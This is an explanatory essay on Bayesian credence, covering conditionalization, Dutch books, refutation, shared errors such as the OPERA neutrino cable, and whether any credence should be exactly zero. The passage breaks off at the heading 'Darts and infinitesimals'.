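# How much probability to give claims that have been refuted, claims that cannot be decided, and the evil demon

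## Credence, evidence and three kinds of doubtful claim

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Most people have a credence of about 0.5 that a tossed coin will land heads. Bayesian epistemology, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is the study of which credences people ought to have and how evidence ought to change them.

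Evidence contradicts some doubtful claims, others have never been tested, and others are mathematical statements that the usual axioms can neither prove nor disprove. In everyday talk all of these "have no proof", which makes it easy to call them false. But "false" could mean a credence of 0, 0.01 or one in a billion. In one respect, the gap between 0 and one in a billion is wider than the gap between one in a billion and 0.5, because evidence can raise a credence from one in a billion to 0.5 but can never raise it from 0.

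### Why credences obey the rules of probability

When exactly one of several possibilities must be true, as with the six faces of a die, the credences in them must be non-negative and add up to 1. The credence in a broader claim, such as "the die shows an even number", must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities it covers. So a person with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow must have a credence of 0.7 in no rain.

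The best-known reason to obey these rules comes from betting. Suppose a person with credence 0.75 in a claim will pay up to $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to 1.05. She pays $75 for a ticket on the claim and $30 for a ticket on its negation. Exactly one ticket pays out $100, so she is certain to lose $5. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. One weakness of the argument is that a person who hates gambling may refuse good bets on things she firmly believes. Another is that losing money looks like a practical failing, which doesn't explain what is wrong with the beliefs themselves.

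A second argument doesn't involve money. It scores credences by their distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The distance is the sum of the squared errors. Credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation score 0.1525 if the claim is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275, which add up to 1, score 0.15125 and 1.05125, so they are closer to the truth by 0.00125 in both cases. For any credences that break the rules of probability, there is a set that follows the rules and is closer to the truth however things turn out.

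### How evidence changes a credence

A person's credence before taking some evidence into account is her prior, and her credence afterwards is her posterior. Most Bayesians hold that she should get from prior to posterior by conditionalization. This means she sets her credence to 0 in every possibility the evidence rules out, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1. If a friend rolls a die out of sight and truthfully reports an even number, her credences in 1, 3 and 5 fall to 0, and those in 2, 4 and 6 each rise from 1/6 to 1/3. She scales them by the same factor because the report is true whether the die shows 2 or 4, so it gives her no reason to change the balance between them. The posterior in a claim equals the prior in the claim and the evidence together, divided by the prior in the evidence.

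Most evidence is less clear-cut than that report, and for such cases it helps to work in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable the evidence is if that hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on a rival, often simply the hypothesis's negation. Write out the conditionalization formula for a hypothesis and again for its negation, divide one by the other, and the probability of the evidence cancels. What remains is Bayes' theorem in odds form:

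**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The ratio measures how far a hypothesis "surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data" (*Bayes' Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003).

*Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom 2022), a set of notes for an MIT course, applies the rule to a screening test for a disease that affects 0.5% of the population. The test is positive for 99% of people who have the disease and, wrongly, for 2% of people who do not. Among 20,000 people, 100 are ill and 19,900 are healthy, so the prior odds are 1 to 199. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.99 divided by 0.02, or 49.5. Multiplying gives posterior odds of 49.5 to 199, about 1 to 4, and a posterior probability of about 20%. Counting people gives the same probability, since 99 of the ill and 398 of the healthy test positive.

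This figure is much lower than many people expect from a test that catches 99% of cases, because the prior was low and most of the positives come from the large healthy group. The evidence was still strong, since it multiplied the odds by almost fifty. A second positive result, if its errors are independent of the first's, would multiply the odds by another 49.5, to about 12 to 1. A negative result on the first test has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 to 0.98 and would have cut the odds to roughly 1 to 19,500.

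A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. Evidence can fit a claim and still lower its odds, so fit is a poor guide. Orloff and Bloom borrow an example from the physicist David MacKay in which two people have left blood at the scene of a crime. One trace is type O, which 60% of the local population have, and the other is type AB, which 1% have. The suspect, Oliver, has type O, so the traces are consistent with his having been there. If he was, the chance of finding this pair of types is the chance that the other person has AB, which is 0.01. If two strangers left the blood, the chance is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.012. The ratio is 0.83, so the blood is slight evidence that Oliver was not there.

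### What happens at exactly zero

If the prior is 0, the prior odds are also 0, and multiplying them by any number still gives 0. A person who gives a claim no credence therefore cannot raise that credence by conditionalizing, however many times they update.

A claim that starts at one in a million and gets four independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as a positive result on the screening test, ends at odds of about 6 to 1 in favour, because each piece multiplies the odds by 49.5 and all four together multiply them by about six million. If the claim had started at 0, four thousand such results would leave it at 0. On 29 May 1919 Arthur Eddington's two expeditions photographed a solar eclipse and found that the Sun bends starlight, as Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted and few physicists expected. A physicist who had given the theory a small credence should have raised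 it a good deal, but by the same arithmetic one who had given it exactly 0 should have kept it there.

Even evidence that would be impossible unless the claim were true cannot raise a credence of 0. Such evidence has an infinite likelihood ratio, but a person with credence 0 in the claim must also have credence 0 in the evidence. Conditionalization divides by the credence in the evidence, so the formula gives no answer. Similarly, a credence of 1 can never fall. This is the reason behind Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to keep 0 and 1 for what logic settles, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* describes it.

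None of this settles which prior to start with. Subjective Bayesians allow any starting credences that obey the probability rules, though some add a few further rules of coherence. Objective Bayesians require more, usually some version of the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities one has no reason to tell apart. The result can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Doctors don't need such a rule for the screening test because they can count patients, but for stranger claims there may be nothing to count.

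### Cheese, a teapot and the sizes of infinity

The claim that the Moon is made of green cheese is refuted because accepted evidence contradicts it. English speakers have used it since at least the sixteenth century as the standard example of something only a simpleton would believe. The Apollo missions brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, according to Scientific American's *Apollo's Bounty*. At the simplest level, the Meteoritical Society divides the rocks into basalts, which are volcanic, and anorthosites, which consist almost entirely of one mineral.

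Some evidence supports the claim that the Moon is made of cheese. In 1970 Edward Schreiber and Orson Anderson compared the speed of sound in the returned lunar rocks with its speed in various materials on Earth, including cheeses. Improbable Research's *Testing the Green-Cheese Theory of the Moon* (2015) reproduces their table, in which the lunar samples are much closer to the cheeses than to terrestrial rocks. Taken alone, and if the only alternative is ordinary terrestrial rock, that measurement has a likelihood ratio above 1 and raises the odds of cheese. But the odds also depend on many other likelihood ratios, and those for the minerals in the samples are so far below 1 that the sound speeds hardly matter.

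The second claim comes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell's essay *Is There a God?* (Russell, 1952). Suppose someone says that a china teapot is orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars and is too small for the most powerful telescopes to detect. This claim is untested. A good enough instrument in the right place could test it, but nobody has made the search. An empty image from one of these telescopes is not evidence either way, because the image would be just as empty with the teapot as without it, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

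Russell complained that many believers talk as though sceptics had to disprove a doctrine, when it is the believers' job to support it. Nobody could disprove the teapot, yet it would be nonsense to call doubt about it presumptuous. He did not say how strong the doubt should be, and credences of 0.3 and one in a trillion both count as doubt.

The third claim is the continuum hypothesis. Mathematicians say that two infinite collections have the same size if their members can be paired one to one with none left over. The whole numbers and the even whole numbers have the same size, because 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on. In 1874 Georg Cantor showed that no such pairing exists between the whole numbers and the real numbers, which are all the points on a continuous line, so the real numbers form a larger infinity. Cantor then asked whether any infinite set of real numbers has a size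 strictly between the two. The continuum hypothesis is that none does.

Cantor failed to settle the continuum hypothesis, and so did David Hilbert, who put it first on his famous list of problems for the twentieth century. Later proofs explained why. Nearly all of ordinary mathematics follows from a list of axioms about sets known as ZFC. Unless ZFC contradicts itself, it can neither refute the hypothesis, as Kurt Gödel proved in 1938, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen proved in 1963. Cohen usually gets the credit for both halves, which Callard and Yourgrau (2026), in *Who Proved the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis?*, think needs explaining. The hypothesis is therefore an independent sentence, a mathematical statement that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Some writers call such a statement "undecidable", always meaning undecidable from particular axioms. Computer scientists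 use the word differently, for whole families of questions that no single program can answer correctly in every case.

Whether the continuum hypothesis is true or false is still disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis*, pluralists such as Cohen hold that the independence result showed the question has no answer, while Gödel and other non-pluralists hold that mathematicians need better axioms.

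### What "no proof" can mean

All three claims lack proof, but that fact is nearly useless for deciding how much credence to give each one. There is plenty of evidence against the claim about the Moon. No one has done a relevant search for the teapot, so the posterior is the same as the prior. The continuum hypothesis has been proved independent of ZFC, so someone who accepts every axiom of ZFC cannot use them to rule out either the hypothesis or its negation.

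"Proof" also changes meaning between them. In *Moon Not Made of Cheese, Physicist Explains*, Steve Mirsky reported a 2011 talk in which the physicist Sean Carroll argued that nobody needs a sample to know that the Moon is not made of cheese, because its mass and density are already known and a cheese Moon would not fit with how the solar system works. According to Mirsky, Carroll added that this is not proof in the sense used in logic or mathematics, and that scientists still judge claims by how well they fit with the rest of what we understand.

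The looser phrase "no evidence" does similar damage, because readers can't tell whether it means that a claim is unchecked or that it is false. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten pointed out that during the coronavirus pandemic journalists wrote that there was "no evidence" of human-to-human transmission, which turned out within about a month to be common, and used the same words about the rumour that vaccine complications had killed 45,000 people. Russell was more careful, writing that he would not assert that the universe has no purpose, only that there was no shred of evidence for one.

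A policy of giving credence 0 to every unproven claim is inconsistent. Neither the continuum hypothesis nor its negation has a proof from the standard axioms, so both would get 0, but the credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1. The teapot raises the same problem, since nobody has proved that it is absent. To rescue the policy, one has to say which side of each question needs the proof, and many people believe that statistics settles this. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and the researcher looks for data that would justify rejecting it. On this view, the teapot's absence is the null hypothesis, and the claim that it exists counts as false until somebody finds it. Does using a null hypothesis really require us to treat unproven claims as false, and if it does, is "false" a credence or only a way of speaking?

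The other question is whether the possibility of an evil demon keeps the credence in every refuted claim, however silly, above zero. René Descartes imagined such a demon as a deceiver powerful enough to produce all of a person's experiences and make them misrepresent the world. If this demon is possible, it might have faked the lunar samples, the laboratory reports and the memory of having read them, and the Moon might be made of cheese after all.

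## What refutation by observation does to a credence

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known account of how observation refutes a theory. The theory entails a prediction, the prediction fails, and so the theory is false. For example, "All ravens are black" entails that the next raven will be black, so a single white raven refutes it. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its premises has to accept that the theory is false. That seems to require giving the theory a credence of exactly 0.

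Conditionalization also reduces credence in a refuted theory to 0, provided that the theory gave the observation a probability of exactly 0 and the observer is certain of what she observed. Real refutations rarely meet both conditions, and when either fails, the theory keeps some credence.

### Theories that rule nothing out

Many theories attach probabilities to outcomes without excluding any. If a coin is fair, the probability of 100 heads in a row is about one in 10³⁰, which is not 0, so no run of heads contradicts the theory that it is fair. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) quotes Popper's view that in such cases falsification takes "a methodological decision to regard highly improbable events as ruled out". A statistician who rejects a null hypothesis is making a decision of this kind. Popper asked how improbable an event must be to be ruled out but declined to name a figure,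 and nobody since has found an answer that everyone accepts.

A result's low probability under a theory is not enough to count against the theory. Every particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has the same probability, about one in 10³⁰, including the jumbled sequences that would make nobody doubt the coin. A hundred heads count against the coin's being fair because a rival theory, that the coin has two heads, makes them certain. Someone who began with a credence of one in a million that the coin had two heads, and was otherwise sure it was fair, should end with a credence of about one in 10²⁴ that it is fair.

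*On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* suggests asking which theories are falsifiable and leaving open when data have falsified one. It calls a theory falsifiable if, for any error rate above zero, some test wrongly rejects the theory no more often than that and, if the theory is false, becomes ever more likely to reject it as the data grow. The theory that a coin is fair is falsifiable in this sense. But because the permitted error rate is never zero, even a theory that fails such a test has not been falsified by Popper's original standard.

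### Where the blame falls

A theory that does make definite predictions usually needs other assumptions to make them. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment tests a group of hypotheses together, including assumptions about the instruments and what else is happening nearby. When the prediction fails, we can deduce only that at least one hypothesis in the group is false.

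Astronomers in the early nineteenth century found that Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated from Newton's law of gravity. Their calculation also assumed that they knew of every large body pulling on the planet. Urbain Le Verrier dropped that assumption and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury's orbit also drifted from the Newtonian prediction, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, near the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success. In 1915 Einstein accounted for the drift with general relativity, so this time the error was in Newton's law.

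When an observation refutes two claims taken together, we can use our credences to divide the blame between them before anyone knows which is false. Suppose an astronomer has a credence of 0.95 in Newton's law and 0.6 that no undiscovered planet is affecting Uranus, and treats the two as independent. Suppose also that the observed drift is impossible if both are true and equally probable in every other case. The drift removes the 0.57 she gave to both being true. This leaves 0.38 on the law with an extra planet, 0.03 on a false law without one, and 0.02 on a false law with one. Scaled up to add to 1, these give Newton's law about 0.88 and "no undiscovered planet" about 0.07. The observation has refuted the pair, but her credence in the law has fallen only slightly because she was much less sure that there was no undiscovered planet.

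### Reports that may be wrong

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey asked what to do when experience makes an observation probable but not certain. His example is a person who looks at cloth by candlelight and thinks it is green, though it might be blue or violet. Jeffrey's rule is to work out one's credence if the observation is correct and if it is not, then average the two, weighted by how probable each case now seems. Suppose a walker at dusk becomes 0.9 sure that she has seen a white raven, and thinks that if it wasn't one, it was a gull. Her credence in the law that all ravens are black would be 0 if it was a white raven, and would stay at its old value, say 0.8, if it was a gull. Her new credence is 0 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08.

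Most people's evidence about the Moon, or anything else in science, comes from other people's reports. Suppose a theory entails that a certain mineral contains no iron, so a test strip dipped in a solution of it will stay white. If the theory is false, the strip will turn blue. The theory starts with a credence of 1/2, and each laboratory's report of the colour is wrong 1 time in 1,000. One report of blue multiplies the odds on the theory by 0.001/0.999, which lowers its credence to 1 in 1,000. If the laboratories make their mistakes independently, each further report of blue multiplies the odds by the same factor, and three such reports in total lower the credence to about 1 in a billion.

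Now suppose all the laboratories bought their strips from one batch. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that iron got into the batch at the factory. If it did, every strip turns blue whatever anyone dips it in.

| Reports of "blue" | Credence in the theory, independent errors only | Credence with a possible bad batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 910 |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 9,900 |
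| 3 | about 1 in a billion | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | about 1 in 10³⁰ | about 1 in 10,000 |

A million reports would also leave the credence at 1 in 10,000. They would make it absurd to suppose that everybody had misread white strips, but they wouldn't help rule out a true theory and a bad batch, because a bad batch would produce the same reports as a false theory.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 depends on the prior as well as on the batch. The shared fault limits the likelihood ratio, so no number of reports from these strips can cut the odds on the theory by more than a factor of 10,000. A theory that started at one in a billion would end at about one in ten trillion. To lower the credence further, the laboratories have to stop sharing the fault. If some of them use a second batch, with its own independent 1 in 10,000 chance of contamination, enough reports from both batches will bring the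 credence down from 1/2 to about 1 in 100 million. Anything the laboratories still have in common could be the source of another shared fault, and Descartes' demon is the most general case, an error common to every observation anyone has ever made.

The credence stays level because the bad batch in this example produces exactly the results a false theory would, misread strips included. With cruder faults, further agreement can lower it. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It adds a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. A 50% credence in guilt then rises to a peak of about 94% after three unanimous identifications and falls to roughly 59% after ten. Witnesses at an unbiased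 line-up miss a guilty suspect about half the time, so the longer an unbroken run of identifications gets, the more likely it is that the line-up was biased.

Gunn and colleagues found a similar limit in the programs cryptographers use to check whether a huge number is prime. A number that is not prime passes each round of the check at most one time in four, and engineers repeat the rounds until the chance of a false pass should be under one in 10³⁸. But a cosmic ray can flip a bit in the computer's memory so that the program accepts every number, and the chance of that over a month is a few in 10¹³. After about twenty rounds, most of the remaining doubt is about whether the computer has failed in this way.

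### Confidence inside and outside an argument

So far the source of error has been something one could list, like a bad batch or a biased line-up. An argument can also go wrong in ways its makers never considered. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a general formula for allowing for this. Let X be some event or claim, and let A be the statement that a given argument about X is sound. Writing P(X | A) for the probability of X if A is true, the rules of probability require that

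**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

An expert's calculation gives only P(X | A), the confidence inside the argument, but anyone who has to act on it needs P(X), the confidence outside the argument. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, then P(X) is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The formula has the same form as Jeffrey's rule, with the soundness of the argument in place of the observation.

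If a refutation is sound, the claim is certainly false, so P(X | A) = 0 and all the remaining credence is P(X | not A) × P(not A). When the refutation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the claim's credence is 1 in 1,000 only if the claim would be certain without the refutation, and lower otherwise.

To show how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get. They divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb released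 15 megatons when they had predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

Their main test case was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, for instance by making a black hole or by turning ordinary matter into "strange matter". Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument took about thirty steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, which is far larger than the risk they had estimated. The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the survival of the Earth and the stars, but in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that observers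 could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived.

However, the example also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. After Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the flaw, their own bound on the risk was less than one in 10¹² per year, lower than the original bound. P(X | not A) is the chance that the conclusion is wrong, given that the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues concede that this factor is the hardest to estimate, and their case against the larger collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, depends heavily on it. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the product P(X | not A) × P(not A) would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw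 would have to be below 0.15%, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument.

One can reply that a flaw in one argument is not enough for a disaster, because the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had given three separate arguments, and all three would have to fail. They argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once, that a stable one could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which known physics makes unlikely, and that white dwarfs and neutron stars would not have lasted as long as they have if such black holes could quickly destroy a planet. Ord and colleagues accept that independent arguments reduce the risk, and the dispute is over how much. The collider has since run for years without disaster, but that hardly helps to settle the dispute, because we would expect it whether the risk was one in a million or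 one in 10⁴⁰.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities lower than one in 10⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. That may be a fair estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. But for the overall chance to be that low, still assuming a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument fails, the chance of disaster if it did fail would have to be below one in 10³⁶, and it is hard to see what could justify that.

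### A badly connected cable

In September 2011 physicists working on OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Neutrinos are particles with very little mass that pass through rock almost undisturbed, and CERN was sending a beam of them to the detector from 730 kilometres away. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported, based on some 16,000 detections, that the neutrinos arrived about 61 billionths of a second earlier than light would have, a discrepancy six times the combined uncertainty. If neutrinos do not travel faster than light and the team had estimated its errors correctly, the chance of so large a discrepancy in that direction was about one in a billion. Taken at face value, the result refuted one of the best-supported claims in physics,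 that nothing travels faster than light.

The team declined to interpret the result and asked other physicists to look for mistakes. In November it repeated the measurement with much shorter beam pulses, timed some 20 neutrinos one by one, and got the same result. This ruled out the possibility that the long pulses had blurred the timing, but the new run used the same clocks as the old one.

The mistake was in the timing. Over the winter the team found a badly connected optical cable in the link that carried the time signal from a satellite receiver on the surface to the clock underground. The bad connection delayed the signal by about 73 billionths of a second. A smaller fault in the clock's oscillator had the opposite effect. With both corrected, the early arrival shrank to 6.5 billionths of a second, within the measurement's uncertainty. A neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, used its own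 timing system and needed only seven neutrinos to find a speed consistent with that of light. By June 2012 four experiments had found this. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011), a page the laboratory later updated, quotes CERN's research director saying the outcome was "what we all expected deep down".

A physicist in 2011 could reasonably expect OPERA's result to be an error. Suppose she had a credence of one in a million in faster-than-light neutrinos, and one in 1,000 in a hidden timing fault of about the right size. Both predict the early arrivals equally well, so the data leave the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the fault. The repeat in November left those odds unchanged because the same fault would have affected it too. The seven ICARUS neutrinos mattered more than OPERA's thousands because a loose cable in OPERA could not affect them.

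### Hypotheses that surprising data revive

Before September 2011, nobody listed a loose cable among their hypotheses about neutrinos. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called such hypotheses "dead". They are so improbable that no one bothers to write them down until data arrive that one of them can explain and the listed hypotheses can't.

His example, from the section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* of his textbook *Probability Theory*, is a published experiment on extrasensory perception. Gloria Stewart guessed cards 37,100 times, with a one in five chance of being right each time. Luck alone should have given her about 7,420 correct guesses, give or take 77, but the published count was 9,410. The likelihood ratio in favour of telepathy over luck is about 10¹³⁶. If those were the only two possibilities, almost any prior would make it nearly certain that she was telepathic.

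Mrs Stewart's scores did not persuade Jaynes, whose credence in telepathy beforehand was about one in ten billion. He pointed out that readers of the report will also consider careless record-keeping, a hidden mirror, the unreported omission of her bad days, and outright fraud, which he grouped together as "deception". Suppose these explanations start with a combined credence of 1 in 1,000 and would produce such scores about as readily as real telepathy would. After the scores, the credence in luck is negligible, the credence in deception is above 0.999999, and the credence in telepathy is about one in ten million.

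Jaynes wrote that sensational reports therefore have "the opposite effect" to the one intended, which is a little too strong. In this calculation the credence in telepathy rises a thousandfold, but it stays tiny because the credence in deception rose by the same factor and had started much higher. The remedy is to make deception less credible. When other scientists doubted a new method of analysing signals from Jaynes and a colleague, the two gave away the software so that anybody could try it on their own data.

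A rejected hypothesis that is later accepted can also be an extraordinary one. When the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as peasant folklore. After a shower of stones fell at L'Aigle in 1803, French scientists studied the fragments, and Laplace changed his mind along with the rest.

### How small a credence may be

Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, disagrees with the philosopher di Bella's principle that without an overwhelmingly strong argument for a claim, we should be less than 99.99999% confident in it. In a footnote, Bradley gives the example that the world does not consist entirely of a one-legged giant. He thinks we should be more confident of this than di Bella allows, even before hearing any argument. If he is right, some claims deserve a credence below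 one in a million, even though people make mistakes at least once in every million judgements.

He is right, and there is also an arithmetical reason. Credences in claims that exclude one another cannot add up to more than 1, so if every claim that lacks a strong argument against it gets at least one in ten million, there can be at most ten million such rivals. But a pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, and after a good shuffle each of them deserves a credence of about one in 10⁶⁸.

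The chance of a bad shuffle is far above one in 10⁶⁸, but this does not raise her credence in any particular order, because she has no reason to think a bad shuffle would favour that order. In the formula of Ord and colleagues, P(not A) is large but P(X | not A) is as small as ever. By contrast, if the safety argument for a collider is wrong, disaster is one of a few things that might happen, rather than one of 10⁴⁰ equally likely alternatives.

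Ord and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that their formula would forbid everything, since no argument can prove beyond all possibility of error that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also note that if nobody could correctly estimate probabilities below one in a million, nobody could run a lottery.

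Both factors are very low for the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese. It could be true only if the lunar samples, the Moon's density and the rest of the evidence were all misleading, which would take a very wide common error. Even given such an error, the Moon could as well be made of chalk, wax or something ordinary. If someone gives the error a probability of one in a million, and cheese a probability of one in a billion given the error, her credence that the Moon is made of cheese is one in 10¹⁵. That is far below anyone's rate of mistakes, but it is not 0, because neither of the numbers she multiplied was 0.

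## Whether any credence should be exactly zero

The rules of probability allow either number in the calculation about the cheese Moon to be 0. Someone certain that no common error had misled the astronomers, or that such an error would never have hidden cheese, would end up with a credence of exactly 0. Would that be a mistake?

### Three principles that forbid zero

Dennis Lindley advised leaving a little probability for the Moon's being made of green cheese, even if only one in a million, because a person who leaves none will be unmoved when an army of astronauts comes back with samples of the cheese. Even one in 10¹⁵ is enough for evidence to change the person's mind, since five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in the claim's favour, would bring the odds to about even. Lindley called his advice Cromwell's rule, after a letter that Oliver Cromwell sent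 to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650, begging its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

Lindley's rule is practical advice. Regularity is the stronger principle that rationality requires a credence above 0 in every possible claim. Strict coherence is a principle about betting. Ordinary coherence forbids only Dutch books, which are sets of bets on which a person is certain to lose. Strict coherence, as the philosopher Abner Shimony defined it in 1955, also forbids sets of bets on which she might lose and cannot gain. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) reproduces his definition. Shimony argued that anyone who is strictly coherent must also be regular, and some writers now use the two names for the same thing.

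How much regularity demands depends on what "possible" means. If it means "not ruled out by logic", regularity demands too much. Tang points out in *Regularity Reformulated* that logic does not guarantee that a person exists, yet it seems rational for her to be certain that she does. Hájek adds in his lecture slides *Staying Regular?* that "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no law of logic, though a rational person may give it credence 0. If "possible" means "consistent with what the person knows", regularity demands too little. Someone who knows that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE could then be certain of it, even though her evidence is open to question. Hájek thinks the most plausible version concerns what is possible from the person's own point of view, which can mean just that she is not certain the claim is false.

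### The case for regularity

The most common argument against credences of 0 is that they make a person stubborn. It assumes that she changes her credences only by conditionalizing, that conditionalizing never raises a credence from 0, and that for anything she thinks possible, some evidence should be able to persuade her of it. If so, she should not give credence 0 to anything she thinks possible. The philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms both argued this way in 1980.

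Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, argues that conditionalizing can raise a credence from 0. The usual formula is undefined when the evidence had credence 0, but Karl Popper and others wrote axioms that treat conditional credences as basic, so a person can have a credence in one claim given a second even if she gives the second credence 0. On these axioms, learning something that had credence 0 can raise the credence of another claim from 0 to any value.

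This reply works only if the evidence also had credence 0, so it does not help someone who gave credence 0 to a cheese Moon. She must have given some credence to the astronauts' coming back with cheese, if only because they might be playing a hoax. Conditionalizing on the samples therefore leaves the cheese Moon at 0, however many samples arrive, and the hoax gets all the credence. Easwaran also argues that staying at 0 isn't stubborn if evidence with credence 0 never turns up. That is fair for a claim that no measurement could ever pick out, such as a dart's landing on one exact point, but not for the cheese Moon, which could be discovered by drilling.

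The betting argument assumes that a person regards a bet as fair when its price equals her credence times the stake, and that no rational person regards a bet as fair if she might lose it and cannot win. Someone with credence 0 in a claim should be willing to give away a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. She gains nothing if the claim is false and loses £1 if it is true. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) calls this argument an "almost-Dutch Book" because her loss is possible but not certain.

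Easwaran answers by assuming only that she favours selling at any price above her credence times the stake and buying at any price below it. At exactly that price she may go by something else, such as the fact that she can only lose, so she can refuse to give the ticket away and still have credence 0. The ordinary Dutch book still works under this weaker assumption. The woman who was certain to lose $5 on her two tickets would still lose $3 if each had cost her a dollar less. But someone who sells the £1 ticket for a penny makes a penny if the claim is false, so she can gain as well as lose.

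In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against credences of zero by measuring the distance between credences in log odds. Ten times the base-10 logarithm of a claim's odds gives its log odds in decibels. On this scale, a person updates by adding evidence instead of multiplying by it. A credence of 0.0001 is about −40 decibels, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 adds 20, which gives −20 decibels, or a credence of about 0.01. The credences 0.502 and 0.503 are less than 0.02 decibels apart, while 0.9999 and 0.99999 are about 10 decibels apart, so it takes far more evidence to move between the second pair. A credence of one in 10¹⁵ is −150 decibels, but a credence of 0 is infinitely far down, so no finite amount of evidence can move a person to it or away from it.

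The log odds show that nobody can get from an ordinary credence to 0 by collecting evidence of finite strength. The blogger DragonGod objected in *P: 0 ⇐ P ⇐ 1* that this doesn't show that starting at 0 is always wrong.

A reader of DragonGod's post pointed out that standard probability theory needs probabilities of both 0 and 1. One of its axioms gives probability 1 to the whole set of possibilities, so "the coin lands heads or it doesn't" must get 1 and its negation 0. Yudkowsky had conceded that without certainty mathematicians would have to rework the theorems that rely on the possibilities adding up to 1. He answered that in the real world a die might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor. Yudkowsky recognized that adding "anything else" to the list of possibilities makes the total 1 again, but he hoped for a theory that didn't need that entry. The reader replied that nobody had produced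 one.

This objection works against the idea that no credence should ever be 0 or 1, but not against Cromwell's rule or regularity, because both make an exception for claims that logic settles. Being certain of "heads or not heads" does no harm, since no evidence could count against it and no bet on it could lose. It is harder to say whether people who make mistakes in arithmetic may be certain even of a sum.

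### Darts and infinitesimals

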